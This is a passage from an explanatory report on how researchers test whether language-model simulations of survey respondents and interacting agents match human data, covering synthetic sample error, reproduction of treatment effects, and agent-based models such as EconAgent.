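| Unresponsive | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Unstable | 70%, 50% | 50%, 30% | 20 points | 20 points |
| Selectively robust | 60%, 58% | 42%, 40% | 2 points | 18 points |

Greiche and colleagues tested the idea with a scenario in which a hospital manager must decide whether to transfer emergency supplies to another hospital or keep them. In one version, the two hospitals shared a regional supply arrangement, and in the other each had its own. The payoffs were the same, but they expected more transfers under the shared arrangement. They wrote each version in four formats and varied how much background the prompt gave.

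When the prompt explained how the arrangement applied to the decision, both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra transferred supplies much more often under the shared arrangement than under separate ones. Sol's decisions also became more stable across formats, but Terra's did not. With separate arrangements and a prompt that stated the manager's responsibilities, Terra's probability of transferring supplies was 89.9% for one prose version and at most 0.9% for the other three formats.

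This was a pilot with one scenario and two models from the same family. No independent readers checked that the four formats meant the same thing, so a difference in meaning might explain part of Terra's jump. The fuller prompts also emphasized the supply arrangement more, which could account for some of the stronger response. Without human decisions for comparison, the test can't show whether a response is the right size. A model that moves from 0% to 100% is responding in the expected direction, but real managers might move only from 40% to 55%.

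### The limits of larger synthetic samples

Stability tests can't detect an error that every run shares, such as a model always overstating support for the tariff by 5 points. Larger samples don't remove it either. For a yes-or-no question with n synthetic answers, the typical error is:

Typical error = √(shared error² + p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the simulated share of supporters. The usual margin of error includes only the second part of the formula. With a shared error of 5 points and simulated support of 50%, it quickly diverges from the total error.

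| Synthetic households | Reported margin of error | Typical actual error | Chance that the 95% interval includes the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 7.1 points | 83% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 5.2 points | 11% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 points | 5.0 points | Almost 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 points | 5.0 points | Almost 0 |

*Synthetic social data* (2025) compared synthetic answers with those of very small groups of real people. One respondent was closer to the human average than the synthetic data was in 47.5% of cases, and two respondents were closer in 60.8%. Estimates from so few people have very large sampling error, so the synthetic data's main problem can't have been too few answers.

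Huang and colleagues' method for choosing the size of a synthetic sample accounts for this limit. In their example, the real share is 40%, the model's share is 60%, and the confidence interval from about 18 synthetic answers excludes the real share. To find a safe number, they take similar questions that real people have answered and gradually increase the number of synthetic answers to each. For a 95% interval, they stop before the intervals miss the human average on more than 2.5% of the questions. This threshold is half the usual 5% because the human averages also contain sampling error. The chosen number applies only to similar questions and to the model and prompt tested, so the supplier would have to repeat the procedure after changing the model or prompt.

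## Testing whether experimental effects are reproduced

A simulation can be wrong about how many people support a proposal and still be right about what would change their minds. Suppose 46% of real households support the overnight tariff with a small discount and 52% with a large one, while the simulated figures are 60% and 66%. Both simulated figures are 14 points too high, but the error cancels out when the supplier subtracts one from the other, leaving the correct 6-point increase. A simulation could also match the 46% exactly but show no response to the larger discount.

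The 6-point increase is a treatment effect, the difference in average outcome between people who receive a treatment (here, the larger discount) and comparable people who do not. Experimenters make the groups comparable by assigning people at random.

### Replaying an experiment or forecasting its result

To test whether a simulation reproduces a treatment effect, researchers replay an experiment whose human result they already have:

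1. Give the synthetic respondents the same materials, questions and answer options as the human participants.
2. Assign each synthetic respondent to a condition at random, and show it only that condition.
3. Analyse the answers in the same way as the original study, with the same rules for excluding participants.
4. Compare the synthetic effect with the human one.

A model that sees both discounts in one request can easily guess that the study is about the discount and exaggerate its effect. Using the same analysis for simulated and human answers matters because a different analysis of the same answers could lead to a different conclusion. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) notes that simulated effects are often in the same direction as human ones, but that it is uncertain whether they support the same conclusions when the same statistical model is used.

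Researchers can instead describe the experiment to a model and ask it to forecast the effect. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports such forecasts for a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 human experts, and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. All the effects came from one study, so the figures may not hold for other topics.

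A forecast takes less computation than a replay and can cover experiments that are difficult to put into a prompt. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, use forecasting for field experiments, which observe behaviour in everyday settings. But a forecast produces no individual answers, so researchers can't check how much answers vary or look for differences between groups. A good forecast also doesn't show that the same model's synthetic respondents would react realistically. *Automated Social Science*, which uses language models to propose experiments and take part in them, found that direct forecasts of the simulated results predicted the direction of effects well but their size unreliably. The forecasts improved greatly when the model was given the causal relationships estimated from the simulations.

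### Direction, significance, correlation and size

Researchers use four measures to compare simulated effects with human ones, and a simulation can do well on some and badly on others.

| Measure | What researchers compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Whether both effects are increases or both are decreases | Guessing is right half the time |
| Significance | Whether both effects are statistically significant | Depends on the number of respondents |
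| Correlation | Whether larger human effects have larger predictions, across many effects | Ignores errors that affect every prediction alike |
| Size | How far each predicted effect is from the human one | Depends on the outcome's scale |

Researchers can easily manipulate significance in a simulation, because they choose how many synthetic respondents to generate, and with enough of them almost any difference becomes significant. A replay that tests significance should therefore use the same number of respondents as the original experiment.

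Simulated effects can correlate with real effects but differ from them in size. Suppose the supplier tests four messages that really raise support by 2, 4, 6 and 8 points.

| Prediction | Message A | Message B | Message C | Message D | Correlation with real effects | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every effect doubled | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 1.00 | 5 points |
| Two weak and two strong messages | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 0.89 | 1 point |
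| The same effect for every message | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Undefined | 2 points |
| No effect for any message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 5 points |

The doubled predictions correlate perfectly with the real effects, so they would identify the best message, but their average error is as large as if the supplier had assumed that none of the messages worked.

Correlations can also be misleadingly high when a set of effects includes both increases and decreases. If the real effects are −6, −4, 4 and 6 points, predictions of −5, −5, 5 and 5 have a correlation of 0.98 with them. These predictions get every direction right but don't distinguish a 4-point increase from a 6-point one. Reporting separate correlations for the increases and the decreases, alongside the overall one, helps.

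### Seventy survey experiments

The strongest evidence that language models can predict treatment effects comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*). They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. They then had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond to each condition, and took the difference in average response between conditions as the predicted effect.

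The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 and covered the same number of experiments, though its other totals differed slightly. Published results may have leaked into GPT-4's training data, but the correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted online by the model's training cutoff. It was also high for well-known open-weight models.

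Human forecasts are a useful baseline because a researcher without a simulation could ask colleagues what they expect. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. According to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study, the model's predictions and human forecasts were more accurate combined than either was alone. This suggests that the model and the human forecasters make partly different mistakes.

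However, the model systematically overestimated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. An experimenter who planned a study around such predictions would recruit far too few people. Suppose the supplier's simulation predicts that a message will raise support from about 50% by 10 points, but the true effect is 5 points. The supplier would need about 390 households in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, but a study of that size would have only a 29% chance of detecting the real one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point effect, it would need about 1,570 households in each group.

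Ashokkumar and colleagues also used a second archive of 15 megastudies, with 606 effects. A megastudy compares many treatments for the same problem in one large experiment. Correlations were lower than in the first archive, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Megastudies are the more relevant test for anyone choosing between similar messages, because ranking twenty messages about vaccination, for example, requires finer distinctions than predicting effects across 70 experiments on different subjects. In those experiments, a model can achieve a high correlation partly by identifying which subjects people rarely change their minds about.

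The model did fairly well across demographic groups, though Bickley reports that it was in some cases more accurate for white and Republican samples. Pew found that digital twins were especially inaccurate about Republicans' opinions. The studies used different models and methods, and their findings are compatible because a simulation can be wrong about what a group thinks and still predict how a message would shift its opinion.

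### Reproduced effects and false positives

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), later published in *Nature Computational Science*, Cui, Li and Zhou used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 to rerun 156 experiments from leading psychology and management journals. Participants in these experiments read about an imaginary situation and say how they would react.

| Result in the original experiments | Result in the simulations, depending on the model |
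|---|---|
| Significant main effect | Reproduced in 73–81% of cases |
| Significant interaction effect | Reproduced in 46–63% of cases |
| No significant effect | Significant in 68–83% of cases |

A main effect is the average effect of a treatment. An interaction effect is a difference in that effect between conditions or kinds of people, as when a discount persuades homeowners but not renters. (Interaction here does not mean people influencing one another, which only simulations with interacting agents can test.) *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) tried to reproduce 133 published findings about the effects of media, and succeeded for 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 27% of the interaction effects. Interaction effects are also harder to replicate with people, because detecting them takes much larger samples.

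The last row of the table shows a serious problem for anyone using simulations to find out whether a treatment works. Suppose 50 of 100 new treatments work. If a simulation gives significant results for 78% of those that work and 76% of those that don't, which are near the middle of the ranges that Cui and colleagues report, 39 effective treatments and 38 ineffective ones will have significant results. A treatment with a significant result would then be barely more likely to work than one picked at random.

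This calculation is somewhat unfair to the models, because an effect that was not significant in the original experiment may still be real, and the human sample may have been too small to detect it. Tsinghua University's article *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* quotes Li's explanation that people are distracted by many thoughts, while repeated calls to one model produce similar answers. The simulated answers therefore vary less within each group. Cui and colleagues accept that the lower variation could mean either cleaner data or exaggerated effects.

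Too little variation can make an effect significant even if its size is exactly right. In the following example, each experiment has 100 respondents per group, who answer on a rating scale.

| Source of answers | Difference between groups | Standard deviation within groups | Standardised effect | Difference divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.2 points | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
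| Simulation with too little variation | 0.2 points | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Simulation with too large an effect | 0.8 points | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

A value above about 2 in the last column counts as significant. The standardised effect, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation, is four times too large in both simulations. Only the difference in points shows that one simulation has the right effect and the other does not. Cui and colleagues found that simulated effects were about two to three times as large as human ones, but they measured size with Fisher's Z, a transformed correlation that also rises when answers vary too little. Part of the exaggeration could therefore be due to a lack of diversity rather than an excessive reaction to the treatment. Researchers should report effects in the original units alongside standardised ones.

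The simulations were less successful on race, gender and ethics. Tsinghua University reports that the models tended to choose ethically "safe" answers even when told to ignore social norms, which Li attributes to safeguards their developers added. An experiment on discrimination might show that people rate the same job application lower when the applicant's name suggests a minority background. A model that avoids discriminatory answers would rate it the same under either name, so the simulated effect would be too small, and halving every simulated effect would not correct this.

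The replays also departed from the original materials. When GPT-4 misunderstood a scenario or kept giving identical answers, the team added explanations and constraints to simulate a more varied population. This is reasonable, since human experimenters also clarify confusing instructions. But if researchers make these changes after comparing the simulation with the published results, they are tuning the simulation, which can inflate the reproduction rate.

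Smaller models tend to reproduce fewer experimental effects. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments in operations management, the study of how firms organise production and sales. The largest Qwen model reproduced seven of the nine, while the 7-billion-parameter version failed on six. Nearly all the models reproduced an experiment on how profit margins affect the quantity a seller orders before knowing demand. They failed most often on an experiment about how waiting times affect purchases.

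### The messenger experiment

The studies by Ashokkumar and by Cui mostly used models from 2023 and 2024. Chidichimo and colleagues tested newer models on an experiment in which people rated policy arguments from 0 to 10. The experiment varied who was supposedly making the argument, which allowed 24 comparisons between messengers. Among the human participants, the average effect was 0.52 points, ignoring direction.

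Grok 4.3 had the smallest average error, at 0.23 points, and Claude Opus 5 the largest, at 1.10. Assuming that the messenger never made any difference would have given an average error of 0.52, more than twice Grok's and less than half of Claude's. For several models, the average error was about as large as the human effect, so researchers would have learned as much about effect sizes by predicting zero each time.

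Some of this error is sampling noise in the human effects. If ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points and 250 people saw each messenger, chance alone would make the measured human effects wrong by about 0.18 points on average. Under those assumptions, Grok's error would be close to the smallest achievable.

Some simulated effects were too small, some were too large, and some were in the wrong direction. An average error doesn't show which of these occurred, and neither does the signed error (the simulated effect minus the human one). A signed error of +0.4 could mean that the simulation increased an effect from 0.5 to 0.9, shrank one from −0.5 to −0.1, or reversed one from −0.2 to 0.2. Only the reversal would lead a campaign to choose the wrong messenger. Researchers should therefore publish each pair of effects, as Chidichimo and colleagues do in a chart.

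### Errors in the human results

Published experimental results are sometimes wrong. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) describes a large replication project, also published in *Nature*, whose success rates were similar across economics, education, business, sociology and political science. A replay tests only whether a simulation agrees with a published result, so a match doesn't count as a success if that result is false.

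This makes high reproduction rates harder to interpret. Suppose only half of 100 published effects are real. A perfect simulation would reproduce about 50 of them, while one that had memorised the literature, or that produced significant results for almost everything, might reproduce 80. The 73–81% reproduction rate in the study by Cui and colleagues is higher than the success rate of the human replications. The two projects retested different studies, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is another reason to pay as much attention to the results for originally null effects as to those for the main effects.

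Publication bias adds another distortion. Anthis and colleagues point out that pressure to publish means only some studies and analyses appear in print, usually those with striking results. Suppose a message raises support by 2 points, and many teams test it with 500 people in each group. The standard error is about 3.2 points, so a team needs an estimate of at least 6.2 points to get a significant result. If journals publish only significant increases, every published estimate will be more than three times the true effect. A simulation that correctly predicted 2 points would then seem to underestimate the effect badly, while one that predicted 7 would seem accurate.

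Small experiments can also show an effect in the wrong direction. With 500 people in each group, a true increase of 2 points will appear as a decrease about a quarter of the time, so researchers shouldn't attribute every disagreement about direction to an error in the simulation.

Preregistered experiments with large samples, like those in the archive that Ashokkumar and colleagues built, are better reference data than a collection of striking published findings. Researchers can also rerun the experiments on new people. Hullman and colleagues describe two studies of digital twins that did this, one by Park and colleagues with about 1,000 participants and one by Toubia and colleagues with 2,058. Both compared the number of published effects that the participants reproduced with the number that their twins reproduced. In a test like this, a simulation can score well for not finding an effect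 that real people don't show either. But the two numbers could match even if the people and the twins reproduced different effects, so researchers also need to compare each effect separately.

Some researchers hope to use simulations to identify doubtful findings. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) compared models' results with human replications of 14 studies from the Many Labs 2 project. It proposes using simulations only to decide which studies to retest with people. This limit is sensible because 14 studies are a small test, and a model that produces significant effects in almost every study would miss many doubtful findings.

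### Using simulated effects to plan experiments

The best-supported use of simulated effects is deciding what to test on people, which Hullman and colleagues call "simulate-then-validate". Researchers simulate several designs, look for problems such as a task participants might misunderstand, and run the most promising design with human participants, whose answers provide the evidence.

Even a moderate correlation can be useful here. Suppose the supplier has ten possible messages whose real effects average 3 points, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If it picks the message with the largest simulated effect, the average real effect of its pick depends on how strongly simulated and real effects correlate.

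| Correlation between simulated and real effects | Average real effect of the chosen message |
|---|---|
| 0, equivalent to a random choice | 3.0 points |
| 0.5 | 4.5 points |
| 0.85 | 5.6 points |
| 1 | 6.1 points |

These figures assume that both sets of effects follow a bell curve. Hullman and colleagues give a correlation of roughly 0.5 for the experiments that Cui and colleagues replayed and 0.85 for those in the working paper by Hewitt and colleagues. The lower figure is the safer assumption for ten similar messages, given the weaker results for megastudies. At that correlation, the supplier would still get about half of the possible gain over choosing at random. Testing the top three messages on real households would improve its chances further and measure the size of their effects.

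The supplier could not use the simulation alone to calculate how much electricity demand the best message would shift, or to conclude that a message with a small simulated effect is useless. It should be especially cautious when conditions differ from those of the original tests. Bickley notes that the evidence from the 70 experiments concerns text-based surveys of Americans. Conditions are very different for a household in another country that receives the message with its electricity bill and may never read it.

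## Testing simulations in which agents interact

The tests described so far compare people who answer alone. But the overnight tariff might also spread because neighbours recommend it to each other, and individual households' survey answers don't show how fast that would happen. Researchers simulate interacting agents to study outcomes like this, which describe a group rather than any one member. Other examples are polarisation, friendship networks and inflation.

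Two classic models of opinion show how the rules of interaction can change a group's outcome. Suppose five people rate their support for the tariff at 0, 10, 50, 90 and 100. In the DeGroot model, people adopt the average opinion of those they are connected to. If all five are connected and also count their own opinion, they all agree on 50 after one round. The Hegselmann–Krause model adds the rule that people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. With a limit of 30 points, the two opponents settle on 5, the two supporters settle on 95, and the person in the middle stays at 50. Both models start with the same opinions and end with an average of 50, but the first produces a consensus and the second produces three camps.

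Accurate answers from individual agents are not enough to validate a simulation in which agents interact. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) observes that researchers often treat evidence that the agents are realistic as evidence that the whole simulation is realistic.

### Different rules, same outcome

Suppose the supplier's town consists of semi-detached houses, so every household has exactly one next-door neighbour. After one year 20% of households have joined the tariff, and after two years 36% have. The supplier considers two explanations:

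- Advertising: each year, every household that has not yet joined has a 20% chance of joining, whatever its neighbour does.
- Word of mouth: 20% of households join at random in the first year. In the second year, a household joins if its neighbour already has, and otherwise doesn't.

Both explanations give exactly the right totals. With advertising, 20% of the remaining 80% join in the second year, which is 16% of all households. With word of mouth, the same number join because 20% of the remaining households have a neighbour who joined. But if the supplier had stopped advertising after the first year, the advertising model predicts that membership would have stayed at 20%, and the word-of-mouth model that it would still have reached 36%.

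Advertising and word of mouth also produce different shares of neighbouring pairs in which both households have joined. After two years, the share is 13% with advertising and 36% with word of mouth, because with word of mouth every neighbour of a household that joined has also joined. The supplier can look up the real figure in its customer records.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) state in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that an agent-based model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an outcome, but not that it is necessary. Matching one well-known pattern is weak evidence for a model if several other models would match it too.

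### Matching several patterns

Agent-based modellers have developed ways to deal with this problem. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) lists several, including pattern-oriented modelling, which Grimm and colleagues set out in 2005. Researchers using this method compare a model with several real patterns at different levels, such as the household, the street and the town. Each pattern may be easy to match alone, but few wrong models will match them all. Household patterns would also expose agents that behave too alike, a fault that a town-wide total can hide.

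Researchers can use the same patterns to choose a model's parameters. They calculate a set of statistics, often called moments, from the real data and from the simulation, and look for the parameters that make the total misfit as small as possible:

Misfit = Σ weight × (simulated statistic − real statistic)²

Suppose the supplier finds that both households have joined in 24% of pairs. This is between the two predictions, so it combines the explanations. In the second year, a household now joins with probability a if its neighbour has not joined and probability b if its neighbour has. After the first year, 64% of households have not joined and have a neighbour who hasn't either, and 16% have not joined but have a neighbour who has. The total after two years is therefore:

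20% + 64% × a + 16% × b

This equals 36% whenever 4a + b = 1. Infinitely many combinations satisfy that equation, including pure advertising (a and b both 0.2) and pure word of mouth (a = 0, b = 1), so the total alone isn't enough to determine a and b. Matching the 24% as well leaves one solution, with a at about 0.10 and b at about 0.60.

The supplier has now used both statistics to set two parameters, so it needs to test the model against a held-out pattern, such as the share of pairs in which both households joined in the second year. The combined model predicts a share of 0.6%.

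This matters because another explanation is that neighbours live in similar homes but don't influence each other. Suppose that in 54% of pairs both households have a driveway where they can charge a car, and that only these households ever join. Each has a 37% chance of joining in the first year and, if it has not yet joined, a 47% chance in the second.

| Model | Joined after one year | Joined after two years | Pairs in which both joined | Pairs in which both joined in year two |
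|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 20% | 36% | 13% | 2.6% |
| Word of mouth | 20% | 36% | 36% | 0% |
| Advertising and word of mouth | 20% | 36% | 24% | 0.6% |
| Similar homes | 20% | 36% | 24% | 5% |

In a town with 200 pairs, the difference in the last column is between about one pair and about ten. If the records show ten, the supplier should drop the combined model, even though it matched every pattern used to build it. The similar-homes model would then be the best of the four, but it could still be wrong. Larooij and Törnberg, citing Windrum and colleagues (2007), note that agent-based models are hard to calibrate and validate because they rest on so many assumptions about behaviour. The more assumptions a modeller can adjust, the weaker the evidence a match with the tuning data provides.

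Researchers can also compare independent models of the same phenomenon. If two teams write their own programs and get the same result, a programming error probably didn't cause it. Software bugs have produced some published findings from agent-based models. But as Larooij and Törnberg point out, agreement with another model is evidence about people only if someone has validated that model. Simulations that use language models are also less independent than they seem, because developers train different language models on much of the same text.

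### How researchers validate simulations with language models

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 papers, found in March 2025, that aim to simulate human social behaviour with interacting language-model agents. To validate their simulations, fourteen relied mainly on resemblance to well-known social patterns, such as echo chambers. Twelve relied mainly on the judgement of people or of other language models, and twelve on comparison with human data, with some papers counted more than once. Fifteen of the 35 used only subjective assessments, and 22 used them as their main method. One person classified the papers, so another might have counted a few differently.

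About half the papers objectively compared some of their results with outside evidence, which the reviewers see as progress over older agent-based models. But the comparison often had little to do with the paper's question. If a simulation is meant to show how a social media platform's algorithm affects its users, realistic writing by the agents is weak support, and evidence about what users share and whom they follow would be more relevant.

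Checking only whether a familiar pattern appears can also miss an error in its strength. One reviewed paper simulated the herd effect on Reddit, where early likes or dislikes influence later readers, and the agents showed a stronger effect than people do. Leakage is another risk, because language models are trained on research that describes these patterns. An echo chamber in a simulation may come from the agents' interaction or from what the model learned in training about social media.

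Most of the papers reported a single run, which Larooij and Törnberg compare to drawing general conclusions from one case study. Cost is part of the reason. They estimate that a run of 100 steps with 100 agents, each having ten interactions per step, would have cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. Testing ten values for each of two parameters, with ten repeats of each combination, would take 1,000 runs and cost about $5,000. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) describes the related practice of presenting a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism.

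*Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the field should stop expanding and agree on standards. It calls for shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible evaluation methods, and warns that people may otherwise use unvalidated simulations for high-stakes decisions. Shared benchmarks would make simulations comparable, but they can't replace tests chosen for a particular use. Larooij and Törnberg also note that agent-based modellers proposed similar frameworks long before language models, and few researchers adopted them.

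Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026), in *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, show how much a simulation's results can depend on choices that have no human benchmark. They ran 595 simulated social networks of 64 to 4,096 agents, varying seven design choices such as the language model, the number of agents and the pattern of who follows whom. The choice of language model mattered most. Training one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on real social media posts made its text slightly harder to tell from human writing and made its agents change their opinions almost four times as often. The researchers had no data on how often real users would change their minds in the same setting, so they warn against using the opinion measures to call one design more realistic than another.

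### Tests against reference models

When no human data exist, researchers can test whether language-model agents follow a mathematical model whose behaviour they already know. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 agents against the DeGroot and Hegselmann–Krause models. The agents held opinions on free markets and planned economies. At each step, an agent read posts written to express its neighbours' current opinions, then updated its own. The researchers compared the new opinion with the one the Hegselmann–Krause formula gave for the same starting point.

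Llama 2 put an agent on the wrong side of the issue in about 12% of updates with the original prompts and 20 agents who were all connected. Slightly rewording the prompts raised this to 44%, and asking for a score directly, instead of first for the side and then for the strength, raised it to 49%. Even removing line breaks and apostrophes changed the results.

Both of the larger changes were to the prompt that converts an agent's written opinion into a number. Much of the extra error may therefore come from measuring opinions rather than from how agents influence one another. The test was also easier than it sounds, because the program itself removed posts that were too far from the agent's opinion and the language model only had to combine the rest.

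Newer models do better on such tests, though not on all of them. Zhang and colleagues compared language-model agents with a set of rule-based models and found that the agents reproduced the group dynamics in most cases. The agents were less consistent when the rules required exact arithmetic, as in a traffic model where drivers adjust to the gap ahead, or fine continuous control, as in a model of flocking birds.

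Passing a test like this shows that agents can carry out a given rule, but it doesn't show that people follow that rule. The Hegselmann–Krause model is a simplification, so agents that depart from it might be more realistic.

### EconAgent and the laws of macroeconomics

*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential simulation of an economy with language models, gave 100 agents a name, age and job. Each month, GPT-3.5 decided how willing each agent was to work and what share of its money to spend. Fixed equations determined everything else. Prices and wages rose if agents wanted more goods than were available, and fell if goods were left over. The government taxed incomes and shared out the revenue equally, and a bank set interest rates.

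Li and colleagues tested whether EconAgent reproduced the Phillips curve, in which wages tend to rise more slowly when unemployment is high, and Okun's law, in which unemployment tends to rise when economic growth slows. It reproduced both, with correlations of −0.62 for the Phillips curve and −0.92 for Okun's law. Unemployment mostly stayed between 2% and 12%. After the third year, inflation stayed between −5% and 5%, while in the older models used for comparison it sometimes exceeded 20%.

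Matching Okun's law is no evidence about the agents. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, rebuilt EconAgent's simulated economy and had agents decide whether to work by the equivalent of a coin toss. The correlation was −0.998, even stronger than EconAgent's. Every working agent produces the same amount, so output falls whenever fewer agents work, whatever their reasons. The simulation therefore matches the law by construction, much as a synthetic population matches the census totals it was fitted to.

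The Phillips curve is more informative because no equation links employment directly to wages. Itkin replaced the language model with simple statistical rules and tried three mechanisms to find out what could produce the curve.

| Mechanism | Strongest Phillips correlation it could produce |
|---|---|
| People work more when prices rise | −0.80 |
| People's spending moves against the economic cycle | About −0.43 |
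| People's willingness to work depends on employment | +0.40, the wrong direction |

Only the first candidate could reach the published correlation of −0.62, so this one number was enough to rule out the other two. A weaker correlation, such as −0.4, would have fitted both of the first two candidates. A further pattern, such as whether people spend more or less when unemployment rises, could then distinguish between them.

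Itkin also did not tune the simulation to reproduce the Phillips curve. He had the language model DeepSeek make several thousand household decisions, fitted a twelve-parameter rule to them, and ran the economy with that rule. When the prompt told DeepSeek to reason before deciding, the Phillips curve correlation was −0.73 or −0.66, depending on how the prompt described inflation. Without reasoning, it was −0.43 or +0.04. A negative correlation therefore emerged without anyone fitting it, but its size depended on the prompt and on the number of agents. In a version with hand-written rules, the correlation strengthened from −0.29 with 20 agents to −0.86 with 500, so a close match with 100 agents is partly a result of choosing that number.

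It isn't clear what the right value would be, either. *SimCity* (2025), a later simulation with language-model agents that also reproduces both regularities, cites research showing that the real Phillips curve is fairly flat and has become flatter in recent decades, so a steeper simulated curve isn't necessarily a better match. Agents don't need a language model to produce these patterns, since *A basic macroeconomic agent-based model for analyzing monetary regime shifts* (2022) obtained both with rule-based agents.

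A stronger test would compare the sizes of several simulated relationships with data from a particular country and period. It would also include household-level patterns, such as how much people cut their spending after losing a job. Those cuts could differ greatly between two economies with the same Phillips curve.

### Generated friendship networks

Simulated diseases, rumours and tariffs all spread along social ties, so a simulation needs a realistic network. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) had language models decide who would be friends among 50 invented Americans, each with a gender, age, race, religion and political affiliation. They compared the resulting networks with eight real friendship networks, including those of students, physicians and prisoners.

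They used several patterns at once, as pattern-oriented modelling recommends. These included what share of the possible friendships existed, how often two friends of the same person were also friends, how many steps separated people, and whether a few people had far more friends than the rest. Classical network models with one or two parameters each tend to miss at least one pattern. For example, one reproduces the few very popular people but not the tight groups of friends.

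The most realistic method had GPT-3.5 Turbo choose friends for one person at a time, while showing it the friendships formed so far. Its average distance from the real networks across the structural patterns was 0.33, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. The best classical model scored 0.50, even after the researchers fitted its parameters to the real networks. The language model produced much less realistic networks when it created the whole network in one request, although it had all the information at once.

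The data on the eight real networks did not include people's politics, so the researchers used other studies to test political homophily, the tendency to befriend people with similar politics. In the simulation, friendships across party lines were 66% rarer than if people chose friends at random. An earlier study had found them 47% rarer on Twitter. In a town divided evenly between two parties, about 17% of friendships would cross party lines at the simulation's rate and about 26% at the Twitter rate.

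The Twitter figure probably overstates real political sorting, because that study selected users who followed politicians. Face-to-face networks are even less divided. One measure, the isolation index, compares how much contact conservatives and liberals have with conservatives. It was 0.53 in the simulation, compared with 0.30 in a study of the people Americans trust and 0.39 among the people they discuss politics with.

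Some larger models were worse. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, no agent had a friend from the other party, and the network split into two separate halves. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and researchers would need to check whether current ones behave differently.

To test possible explanations, Chang and colleagues also shuffled the profiles so that politics was no longer related to race or religion, but political sorting was still the strongest kind. Adding interests did not help, because the model generated interests that matched people's politics. It gave an interest in "social justice" to 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans.

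A network like this might be adequate for studying how a disease spreads if people's politics don't affect transmission. It would be a poor basis for studying polarisation, because the simulation would start with too few ties between members of different parties. If arguments then failed to spread between the parties, the researcher might blame the platform's algorithm for a division that the language model had built into the network.

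### Knowing an effect and reproducing it

GPT-4's simulated answers predicted treatment effects well in the 70 survey experiments described earlier, but each respondent answered alone. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current models can reproduce effects that depend on interaction. Its benchmark, REFLEX, has 30 tasks based on classic human studies of topics such as cooperation, markets, networks and social norms.

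The researchers tested each model on every task in two ways. In the knowledge test, they gave the model a description of the study and asked it to predict the direction of the effect. In the simulation, the model played all the participants over one or more rounds, with and without the intervention. Each simulated participant was shown only what a real participant would see, and the researchers scored what it did, such as how much money it contributed or whom it voted for. The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction, so guessing would give about 0.

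| Model | Knowledge score | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.53 | 0.14 |

All eight models in the study did worse in the simulation. GLM-5.3 did best, but only 66% of its simulated effects went in the right direction, while 21% were reversed and the rest were absent. The average simulation score was 0.53 for tasks about markets, reputation and labour, but only 0.01 for tasks about networks and communication.

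Zheng and colleagues use a small game to show that a simulation can get the effect of an interaction wrong even when each agent seems accurate. Two players each choose A or B at random, then choose again, and they succeed if their second choices match. The first player always repeats the same choice. If the second player can't see it and also repeats, they match half the time. When the second player can see the first player's choice, a human copies it and the players always match, but a simulated player chooses the opposite and they never match. Showing the choice therefore raises success by 50 percentage points among humans and lowers it by 50 points in the simulation. Yet each player, human or simulated, still chooses A half the time in every round, so a test of individual choices would not reveal the error.

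They call the build-up of such errors a "bias cascade", and predict that it will be worse when more steps separate the intervention from the outcome. Simulations were less likely to get the direction right in tasks with more steps, such as those where the outcome built up over several rounds. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because there were only 30 tasks, and those with more steps may also be harder for other reasons.

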